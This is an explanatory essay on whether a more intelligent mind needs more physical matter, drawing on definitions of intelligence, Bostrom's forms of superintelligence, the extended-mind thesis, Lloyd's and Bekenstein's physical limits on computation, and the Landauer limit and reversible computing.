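# Does more intelligence require more matter? Physical and informational limits on the growth of minds

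## What the question asks and how to count a mind's resources

A mind needs physical material to think, such as neurons in an animal or chips in a computer. This material is called the mind's substrate. The question is whether a mind can become more intelligent only by using more substrate, or whether better organisation, more time or more knowledge can have the same effect. Physics, computer science and philosophy are all relevant to the answer.

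Two computers with the same mass, chips and power supply can take very different amounts of time to solve the same problem. Suppose each has to find the shortest route for a van that leaves a depot and makes 20 stops. One runs a program that tries every possible order of the stops. There are about 2.4 billion billion orders, so checking a billion a second would take roughly 77 years. The other runs a program that finds the best way to cover each small group of stops, stores the results in a table, and uses them to work out the best way to cover larger groups. That takes about 420 million steps, or less than half a second at a billion steps a second. Both programs find the same route. The computers differ only in how their matter is arranged, specifically in the pattern of charges in memory that stores the program.

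Few people would call a route planner a mind, but researchers seek the same kind of gain for intelligence in general. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) say that a key goal of their field is to find the algorithms that yield the most intelligence per unit of computing resources.

A bit is a two-way distinction, such as a 0 or a 1. An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as flipping a bit. Memory is the stock of bits that a system can hold and later retrieve. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the step before, and parallel when different parts of the machine can do different steps at the same time. The table-building program can handle all groups of five stops in parallel, but it must finish them before it starts on groups of six. Adding processors speeds up only the parallel part of a job, so if a tenth of the job is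 serial, it can run at most ten times as fast.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition is one sentence long: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They proposed it while examining more than 70 others, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

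π is the agent, μ is an environment (a kind of problem that gives rewards), and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, with a maximum of 1. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its description. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the measure as the sum of how well the agent does in every computable environment, with simpler ones counting for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because K is not computable, but it can still be used to rank some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because chess carries little weight and the machine could do nothing else. Legg and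 Hutter place it below a crude learner that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards.

The formula has no term for mass, energy or computing time. Legg and Hutter left them out on purpose and call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Leaving out mass keeps the question about matter open. If they had defined intelligence as ability per gram, a mind could become more intelligent by losing mass while its ability stayed the same.

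The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to its priors (the knowledge it has before it starts to learn), its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation that the tasks demand. If two systems begin with similar priors and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure used.

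Chollet holds knowledge fixed because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill just by giving it more knowledge. One of his examples is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of past situations, each with a suitable response, and answers a new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited training data, such a table can master any video game. The extra data doesn't improve its ability to generalise, which depends on the rule for finding the nearest match and not on how much the table contains. But a larger table needs more memory, and therefore more matter, so in this case adding matter increases skill without increasing intelligence as Chollet defines it.

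The choice of definition therefore determines part of the answer. Suppose someone loads a medical textbook onto a computer, which can then diagnose illnesses it could not before. On Legg and Hutter's measure, its intelligence has risen, if only slightly, because it does better in some environments and no worse in the rest. On Chollet's measure, its intelligence has not risen, because the textbook counts as prior knowledge, which a fair comparison must control for.

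Knowledge and intelligence are harder to separate when the knowledge is about how to learn. Chollet treats learning strategies as part of intelligence, but concedes that the border between them and ordinary knowledge is subjective, since knowledge makes skills easier to acquire. A student who has learned calculus will learn physics faster, for example, and it is hard to say whether the calculus counts as ordinary knowledge or as part of the student's intelligence. Chollet also does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

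In the broader sense, intelligence is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of problems, including problems new to it. This sense is more useful for a question about matter because it allows matter, time and knowledge all to be possible causes of the ability. It includes new problems to account for Chollet's warning, since a system that improves only on familiar problems may merely have stored answers.

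### Thinking faster, thinking better and thinking as a group

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

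A faster mind needs faster parts, but not necessarily more of them. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of an emulated brain that runs at ten thousand times the biological rate, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, derives the same factor from hardware speeds. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor steps in series, the machine would still be about 10,000 times faster. This estimate covers only the rate of serial steps, not the number of transistors such a mind would need, which could be very large because brains do most of their work in parallel.

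Legg and Hutter's measure also does not account for speed, because the agent and environment take turns and it doesn't count how long a turn takes. A sped-up copy of a mind would get the same score as the original. The copy would have an advantage only on problems with deadlines, though most real-world problems have them.

Collective intelligence has the most direct link to matter, because each new member adds the mass of another brain. How much the extra mass helps depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. A group has to split the work into parallel parts, and communication between them adds overhead. A group can also improve without adding members or mass, by organising itself better. One reader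 who commented on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. The estimate rests on the reader's own counts from lists of advances and doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, a larger group does not automatically achieve more.

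The need for matter is hardest to predict when intelligence grows in quality. More time does not help a mind with a task entirely beyond it. A dog with ten thousand years to think would presumably still not discover algebra. It might need more neurons, or a different arrangement of the neurons it has. Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, their demands for matter would differ only at the start. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, finds Bostrom's claim odd when applied to a mind that is merely faster.

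### Three questions that can have different answers

"Does more intelligence require more matter?" can mean several things. The marginal question is whether each gain in intelligence requires more matter. The ceiling question is whether there is a limit to how much intelligence a fixed amount of matter can support. The bottleneck question is which resource (matter, energy, time or knowledge) limits a given mind.

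For the computer that was trying every order of the stops, the answer to the marginal question is no, because a new program improved its performance enormously without adding to its mass.

The answer to the ceiling question is yes. For 60 stops, the table would need about 70 billion billion entries, far more than an ordinary computer can store. A cleverer program might need less memory, but the number of possible programs is limited. A computer with N bits of memory can start from at most 2^N different contents, programs included, so some setting of the memory gives the best performance the machine can ever reach. Rebuilding the chips could raise this maximum, up to whatever limit physics places on the bits and operations in a kilogram.

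If the machine runs the good program but uses a map made before a bridge on the route closed, it will take half a second to find the shortest route on that map, which the van cannot drive. More chips would produce the same useless route sooner. The machine lacks a single fact, so its bottleneck is knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch regards knowledge as the scarcer resource for minds in general.

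### Where a mind's matter begins and ends

The argument about memory settings treats the computer as isolated from its surroundings, but few minds work that way. A person multiplying two long numbers, for example, writes the intermediate results on paper. Any claim about how much matter a mind uses therefore depends on an accounting boundary, which specifies the matter and energy that count as the mind's resources. The boundary might include only the processor, or also its power supply, cooling, records and tools. If only what is inside the skull counts, a scholar uses about 1.4 kilograms of matter to think. Including a notebook adds a few hundred grams, and including a library of a million books, at half a kilogram each, adds 500 tonnes.

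In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's cognition if we would readily call it cognition were it inside the head. They cite research on the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape will fit.

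Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum he looks up the address, just as his counterpart Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the address before he looked, and that part of his mind is on paper. Four features of the case support them. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant, he can get at its contents without difficulty, he trusts what he finds there automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time. (They regard the last feature as debatable.)

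The library does badly on this test. The scholar often acts without consulting it, has to travel and search to use it, and has never read most of it. Clark and Chalmers likewise exclude a guidebook that Otto consults once and, for most people, the Internet. So even on a generous view of the mind, the library's 500 tonnes don't count as part of the scholar's mind. A stricter view would also exclude the notebook, on the ground that real cognitive resources go wherever the thinker goes. Clark and Chalmers answer that portability matters only because it makes a resource reliably available, as Otto's notebook is. The philosopher Brie Gertler rejects their proposal and denies that the dispute is merely about words, since both sides take the boundary of the mind to mark out the self.

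An account of a mind's resources doesn't have to settle what belongs to the self, but it must be consistent. If the scholar gets credit for answers found in the library, the account should include the library's mass. The same rule applies to the van. The better program added no mass to the computer, but somebody had to devise it, and Chollet holds that when an engineer writes a solution into a program, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. The gain required no extra matter if the account covers only the computer. If it includes the programmer, the gain also depended on a human brain, though that brain already existed and grew no heavier.

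### The argument from computation to matter

A short argument that more intelligence requires more matter is that intelligence needs computation, and computation needs matter. Resch (2023) makes a careful version of this argument in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, a post to a futurist mailing list. He infers from the physicist Seth Lloyd's limits on computation that intelligence must also have a physical limit. He writes that, roughly, computing speed depends on mass, and memory depends on mass and volume, but a larger volume slows down any work that can't be done in parallel.

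Resch's conclusion answers the ceiling question. The short argument is broader, covering every gain in intelligence, and its premises do not support that. For example, baking needs an oven, but a baker whose oven is half empty can bake more bread without buying a second one.

Let I*(m) be the highest intelligence that any arrangement of a mass m could reach with a given supply of energy, time and knowledge. A mind of that mass has an intelligence I no greater than I*(m). If I is lower than I*(m), some rearrangement of the same matter would make the mind more intelligent. If I equals I*(m), a further gain requires more matter, as long as energy, time and knowledge stay fixed.

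Using a mind's resources "fully" has to mean more than keeping them busy. The computer that tried every order of the stops would have kept its processor busy for 77 years with no spare capacity, but nearly all of those operations would have been unnecessary, and most of the memory that could have held the table would have been empty. The same may be true of a brain in which every neuron is active, so evidence that a mind is working as hard as it can does not show that it needs more matter to become more intelligent.

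## What physics allows a kilogram to compute and remember

Better chips let the same mass of computer do more, up to the physical limits on how many operations a kilogram can perform in a second and how many bits it can hold. Quantum mechanics limits the operations and thermodynamics limits the bits. Neither limit depends on the machine's design, so both apply to brains as well as to chips.

### Energy and the number of operations

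An operation must take a machine from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can always distinguish two states if they are orthogonal. The limit on computing speed comes from how quickly a system can move from one state to an orthogonal one.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this depends on the system's average energy. Any quantum state is a combination of components, each with a definite energy E_n and a weight p_n, and the weights add up to 1. Each component rotates like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the state and its starting point is

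S(t) = Σ p_n · e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. At the start all the hands point the same way and the overlap is 1. The system reaches an orthogonal state when the hands cancel out and the overlap is 0. Components with little energy turn slowly, so a system with a low average energy takes longer to get there.

To find out how long, Margolus and Levitin use the fact that cos x is never less than 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) when x is zero or more. (Here π is the number 3.14, not an agent.) Applying this to every component and adding up gives

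Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of the overlap, and E is the average energy, counted from the lowest energy the system can have. When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ. The time is therefore at least πħ/2E.

Some systems do reach this minimum. One example is a state with half its weight at the lowest energy and half at twice the average energy E, measured from that lowest level. The phase of the first half stays fixed while the phase of the second makes half a turn, which takes exactly πħ/2E. At that point, their contributions to the overlap with the starting state cancel. Such cases are rare. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a state that gives some probability to every possibility open to the system cannot reach the limit.

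A system with average energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". Its energy is mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy equally among N logic gates (the devices that carry out single operations) doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs at 1/N of the speed.

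This figure is a high estimate for two reasons. First, a system can sustain the full rate only by alternating between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that it can move through a long sequence of different states at only half that rate, or 2.7 × 10^50 a second for Lloyd's laptop. Second, using mc² assumes that the computer can use all of its mass as energy for computing, whereas in a real laptop nearly all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles. The formula counts the energy that the machine contains while it works, which it can in principle recover afterwards. The heat it gives off when it erases bits is not included.

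Hans-Joachim Bremermann, of the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed a similar limit in 1962. A signal of energy E can't contain angular frequencies above E/ħ. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* recounts that Bremermann used this maximum as the bandwidth in Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a channel can carry. His limit is mc²/h (where h = 2πħ), or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram. Lloyd's is exactly four times as high, since 2E/πħ equals 4E/h. Lloyd notes that critics have faulted limits of Bremermann's kind for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and for ignoring cases in which several states share the same energy. The closeness of the two results doesn't answer those criticisms, because any limit built from energy and Planck's constant alone must be a multiple of E/h.

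### Entropy and the number of bits

Since m bits have 2^m possible settings, a system with W distinguishable states can hold log₂ W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the number of bits it can hold is its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Entropy here measures how many states the machine could be in, not how disordered it is, though the machine is in only one of those states as it computes.

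Nobody has the complete theory of particles and gravity needed to calculate exactly how many bits a kilogram of matter in a litre can store. Lloyd estimates the number by treating the computer as a box of light. If photons hold all the kilogram's energy, their temperature is about 590 million kelvin and their entropy is enough for 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Leaving out other particles makes little difference, because even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the figure only tenfold.

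Unlike the limit on operations, the limit on memory depends on volume as well as mass. In Lloyd's formula, the entropy, which sets the number of bits, grows as the three-quarter power of the energy and the one-quarter power of the volume. Doubling the mass in the same litre gives about 68 per cent more bits. Spreading the original kilogram over 16 litres would double its memory without adding mass, but each bit would flip half as often because the same number of operations would be divided among twice as many bits.

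The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit in 1981, while trying to protect the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never falls. If someone dropped a box with a great deal of entropy and very little energy into a black hole, the box's entropy would disappear and the hole would grow too little to make up for it. Bekenstein concluded that no such box can exist. In bits, his bound is

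I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object. This comes to about 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A brain of 1.4 kilograms with a radius of 6.7 centimetres could hold no more than 2.4 × 10^42 bits.

The Bekenstein bound is much looser than Lloyd's estimate because it applies to every kind of object, not only to hot radiation. For a spherical laptop of one kilogram and one litre, it allows 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times as many as the box of light can hold.

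Physicists also disagree about what the Bekenstein bound limits. Horacio Casini proved a precise version in 2008, which concerns how well measurements inside a region can distinguish matter from empty space. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) describe the broader reading, that matter can carry only so much information of any kind, as "folklore rather than established fact". They tested it on a channel between a sender with access to all of space and an accelerating receiver who sees only part of it. The bound held for ordinary bits and for quantum bits. It failed for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for tasks like checking whether two quantum states match, but held again once they restricted the space and energy of both sender and receiver. A brain writes and reads its memories inside its own skull, which seems to fall under the restricted case,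 so the doubt probably doesn't matter much for minds.

### A kilogram compressed into a black hole

Lloyd's laptop is highly parallel. Light takes about 3 × 10^−10 seconds to cross it, and in that time each bit can flip roughly ten billion times, so distant parts must do most of their work without exchanging signals. A smaller machine would be better for serial work because signals would cross it in less time.

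The smallest possible one-kilogram computer is a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. Compressing the kilogram doesn't change its energy, so it can still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, but it holds only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 terabytes. It holds less because the Bekenstein bound limits memory in proportion to radius for a given energy. A black hole holds as many bits as the bound permits for its size, and putting this radius into the formula gives Lloyd's figure for its memory.

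Because so few bits share the operations, each bit flips about 10^34 times a second. A signal can still travel around the edge of the black hole in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip. Every bit can therefore influence every other within a single step, which makes the computation fully serial.

A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Someone would have to read its answer from the radiation it gave off as it evaporated. Lloyd says this could work only if black holes process the information that falls into them and then release it, and whether they do was unsettled when he wrote.

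### What ordinary matter could do

The ultimate laptop is hardly more practical than the black hole. To use all its memory, it must turn all its matter into energy, becoming a plasma at close to a billion kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would require a power throughput of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. At that rate, the laptop would use energy equivalent to its entire mass several times in a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run well below its maximum speed.

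He therefore gives a second set of figures for matter that stays in the form of atoms. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit, and the electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the operations, each bit could flip about 10^15 times a second, and the kilogram would perform about 10^40 operations a second.

| One kilogram arranged as | Operations per second | Bits | Flips per bit per second |
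|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation in one litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 |

Parts of this machine already exist. When Lloyd wrote, experimental quantum computers were already storing single bits on single atoms and nuclei, and their gates ran as fast as physics allows for the small amount of energy in them. Nobody has shown how to do the same with every atom in a kilogram. Reading the memory would also be slow. A kilogram would hold about 10^25 bits, and reading them one after another at a trillion bits a second would take about 300,000 years.

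### Whether energy really limits speed

Margolus and Levitin showed how quickly a system can pass through distinguishable states. Lloyd's limit on operations also assumes that each operation requires a new distinguishable state, which they did not prove.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a computer need not enter a new distinguishable state at every step. He describes a quantum computer with a built-in clock made of a row of qubits (two-state quantum systems that can be in combinations of 0 and 1). Each time the clock advances one place, the machine carries out one step of its program. Jordan starts the clock in a broad wave, spread over about as many places as the program has steps. The wave moves along the row as the program runs, but it is so broad that after any one step it still overlaps almost completely with where it was before. Over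 the whole program it passes through only about three distinguishable states, whether the program has a thousand steps or a billion.

Jordan adds idle steps before and after the program so that the wave does not begin or end on a half-finished calculation. In his example, four-fifths of the steps are idle, and a measurement at the end has at least an 88 per cent chance of finding the program complete. The run takes about as long as the minimum time for flipping a single bit with the same energy. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps always happen in the right order.

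Jordan concludes that energy alone sets no limit on the speed of computation. He still doubts that unlimited speed is possible, and looks for further assumptions that would restore a limit. Capping the strength of the forces between the machine's parts might be enough. With those forces fixed, his machine gets no faster as programs grow longer. In one version its speed stays constant while the spread in its energy shrinks, and in the other its speed falls but its energy falls faster. To increase the speed without limit, he would have to strengthen the forces as the program grew, and he leaves open whether another design could avoid this. It is also unknown whether such a machine could tolerate noise.

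The density of qubits and the speed of signals set a firmer limit, because two neighbouring qubits can't interact in less time than a signal takes to pass between them. Suppose a litre contains 10^25 atoms, each serving as a qubit. Neighbours are about 5 × 10^−10 metres apart, and light crosses that gap in about 1.5 × 10^−18 seconds. If every atom interacts with one neighbour at a time, the kilogram can perform at most about 3 × 10^42 two-qubit operations a second. This calculation doesn't use energy, yet its result is only a few hundred times higher than Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

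Jordan's machine also saves energy by using more matter. In its basic form, the clock needs about one qubit per program step. He can shorten the clock, but only by making more qubits interact at once. His objection therefore weakens the case for 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second as a strict limit, but a kilogram of atoms still has a limit close to the one Lloyd gave.

### The Sentience Quotient

Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an essay on alien minds for the magazine *Analog*, used Bremermann's limit to put every possible mind on one scale. His Sentience Quotient (SQ) is

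SQ = log₁₀(I/M)

where I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits a second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram. Bremermann's limit puts the top of the scale at +50. Freitas set the bottom at −70, for a single neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. He gave humans +13, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s +9, and the Venus flytrap, which counts two touches before it snaps shut, +1.

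The human score depends on which mass is counted. Freitas reached +13 from a single neuron, which he assumed weighs 10^−10 kilograms and processes at least 1,000 bits a second. *Xenology*, a longer manuscript he had circulated privately in 1979, credits a 70-kilogram person with at least 10^12 bits a second, or about +10. Counting only the 1.4-kilogram brain divides the mass by 50 and raises the score to about +12.

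The SQ measures how densely a brain processes information, not how intelligent it is. The slow and fast route-planning programs, for example, can have the same SQ, because they can run on the same computer at the same number of bits a second. Freitas acknowledged that a badly programmed brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid. He meant the scale to mark the most that a brain could achieve.

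The SQ doesn't do that well either, because it divides by mass. A brain twice as heavy that processes twice as much has the same SQ, even if the extra tissue lets it solve problems that the smaller one can't. Freitas observed that animals from insects to mammals score within a few points of humans. A honeybee and a person get similar amounts of processing from a gram of nerve tissue, but the SQ doesn't count how many more grams the person has. Legg and Hutter objected to dividing ability by brain size for much the same reason.

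### How far known minds are from the ceiling

An estimate of the computing power needed to do what a brain does is a better starting point for a comparison with Lloyd's limits. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this. He counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with many digits. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He warns that these are rough calculations and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

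A FLOP consists of many of the elementary operations that Lloyd counts, so Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP a second must be converted before it is compared with Lloyd's 10^40. Suppose, generously, that each FLOP takes 100,000 elementary operations. Carlsmith's figure then becomes 10^20 operations a second. Lloyd's limit for 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter is 1.4 × 10^40, about a hundred billion billion times higher. Even at 10^21 FLOP a second, the limit would be about a hundred trillion times higher. An error of a factor of a thousand in the conversion would still leave a very large gap.

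The comparison counts only useful computation. The atoms in a brain change state constantly, and if every change counted as an operation, the brain would be much closer to the limit. Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, so his estimate excludes changes that contribute nothing to thought. He also assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, and he notes that these requirements are often harder to meet than the one for computing power.

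The gap in memory is much smaller. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10^16 bits, to store the strengths of all its connections. At one bit per atom, 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter could hold 1.4 × 10^25 bits. If Izhikevich's figure is roughly right for a human brain, the physical limit is about 200 million times higher, a gap nearly a trillion times smaller than the one in operations. A one-kilogram black hole couldn't store all the connection strengths, because it holds fewer than half the bits needed.

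There is therefore a ceiling for minds in general, not only for computers with a fixed set of chips. A given mass of atoms, in a given volume and with a given time to work, can perform only so many operations on so many bits, so no rearrangement of the atoms can improve performance beyond some limit. Volume and time have to be specified because a kilogram can hold more bits by spreading out. Nobody knows how intelligent a mind at the ceiling would be, since the limits are on operations and bits, and a wasteful program could use up any number of them.

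Known minds are so far below these limits that the limits can't explain why they aren't more intelligent. About eight micrograms of Lloyd's ordinary matter could store the connections in Izhikevich's simulation and perform far more operations than Carlsmith thinks a brain's tasks require. A mind built at that density would need more matter for memory long before it needed more for operations.

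## The energy cost of thinking and what it does to the need for matter

Lloyd's limits leave out the heat that a computer gives off when it erases information. This heat depends on temperature, not mass, but most ways of reducing it use more matter.

### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer described this cost in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value, such as 0, whatever it was before, so two possible starting states lead to the same final state. But under the laws of motion, different starting states of an isolated system always lead to different final states. The difference between 0 and 1 must therefore survive outside the bit, in the motions of atoms that nobody tracks, and energy in such motions is heat.

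The second law of thermodynamics gives the amount. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and after erasure its entropy is zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules a bit.

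A human brain uses about 20 watts, according to Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. If all that power went on erasing bits as cheaply as the limit allows, the brain could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (Body temperature is slightly above 300 kelvin, which lowers the figure by about 3 per cent.)

Brains operate much closer to this limit than to Lloyd's limits. Carlsmith's estimate implies that a machine could match a brain with 10^20 elementary operations a second. If each operation erased a bit, the machine would need at least 0.3 watts. A brain uses about 70 times that much power.

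A machine that erases a bit at every step will run short of power long before matter. If a kilogram of ordinary matter worked at Lloyd's rate of 10^40 operations a second and erased a bit each time, it would give off at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts of heat at room temperature. That is about 160 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth.

### Experiments and objections

In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released by erasing a bit. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, about two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. The laser gave the bead two resting places, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the two places, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They calculated from the bead's path how much heat it gave to the water. Fast erasures released more heat than the limit of kT ln 2. As the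 team slowed the cycle, the average heat fell towards that limit and levelled off there.

Other experiments have come close to the limit with devices more like computer memory. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues flipped tiny magnets using 4.2 × 10^−21 joules each, 44 per cent above the minimum. In 2020 Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed that erasing a bit in a limited time takes extra work, which halves when the time doubles, so a machine can reach the limit exactly only by working infinitely slowly.

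Experiments on particular devices can't show that every device obeys the limit. The philosopher of science John Norton argued in *Eaters of the lotus* (2005) that the usual proofs don't show it either. A memory cell holding a 0 stays at 0, unlike a gas molecule, which wanders around its box, so in his view our ignorance of the cell's value doesn't give it thermodynamic entropy. He attributes the heat in standard erasures to lowering the barrier between 0 and 1, which lets the cell's state spread out uncontrollably. He argues that nobody has proved that every method of erasing needs such a step.

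Defenders of the limit reply by imagining an engine that runs on a single gas molecule in a box. The engine slides a partition into the box and records which side the molecule is on. The molecule then pushes the partition along the box, turning kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. The engine has to erase its record before the next cycle. If erasing it took less than kT ln 2 of work, the engine could turn heat from a single source into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids. In 2007, James Ladyman and colleagues based a general proof on a cycle of this kind. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda also derived the limit from the second law.

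These replies make the limit about as secure as the second law, which is enough for a question about minds. Norton's later objection, in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), matters more in practice. He argues that random thermal motion disturbs any molecular-scale process, so completing one reliably creates much more entropy than k ln 2. Bérut's experiment doesn't settle this, because its result includes the heat that the bead gave to the water but not the far greater power used by the laser.

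### Computing without erasing

Many operations erase no information. A machine can undo a bit flip, for example, by flipping the bit again. An AND gate does erase information. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so three different pairs of inputs give 0, and the gate keeps no record of which pair it received. Reversible computing uses only operations that the machine could run backwards, so it has no minimum heat per operation.

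Landauer at first doubted that reversible computing would be useful, according to *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021). A program produces many intermediate results, and a machine that can't erase them soon fills up. Charles Bennett solved this in 1973. His method runs the program forwards, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program backwards, which removes the intermediate results. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that the computer then has to dissipate energy only to set the input and write the output.

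Running a program reversibly takes more time and memory. The better of the two route-planning programs takes about 420 million steps for 20 stops and stores a table of about 21 million entries. A reversible version would take another 420 million steps to run backwards. If it kept one result for each step, it would also store about 20 times as many results as the table holds.

Bennett showed in 1989 how to save most of this memory by taking still more time. The machine divides the program into segments, stores its state at a few checkpoints, and recomputes earlier states when it needs them to clear a checkpoint. In the simplest version, a program of 1,024 segments never needs more than 11 checkpoints at once, but the machine has to run segments 59,049 times in total instead of 1,024. To save energy, a reversible machine therefore needs either more matter for memory or more time.

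However well it used these methods, a mind could not avoid erasing information altogether. It can remove its own intermediate results by running its program backwards, but it can't do this with what it sees and hears, because that information comes from outside. It must either keep such information or use energy to erase it. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, regard observing the world and forgetting what no longer matters as features of any physical mind, and both give off heat.

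Correcting errors also takes energy. Heat sometimes flips a bit, and a correction takes a bit that might be right or wrong and makes it right, so two possible states again become one. The machine can move the error into a spare bit, but it must eventually reset the spare. Preparing fresh memory takes just as much energy, at least NkT ln 2 for N blank bits, according to Sandberg and colleagues.

Extra matter can reduce errors in memory. Heat can push a memory cell over the energy barrier between its two states, but the chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier rises. The cell can also cross by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Sandberg and colleagues give a formula in which tunnelling becomes exponentially less likely as the cell gets larger and its moving part heavier. A heavier memory therefore needs fewer corrections and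 uses less energy on them.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Vaire, a company founded in London in 2021, is trying to build commercial chips on these principles. Kahn (2025) reported in May that the company claimed early tests of its components indicated they could halve the electricity used for many computations, though nobody had independently verified this.

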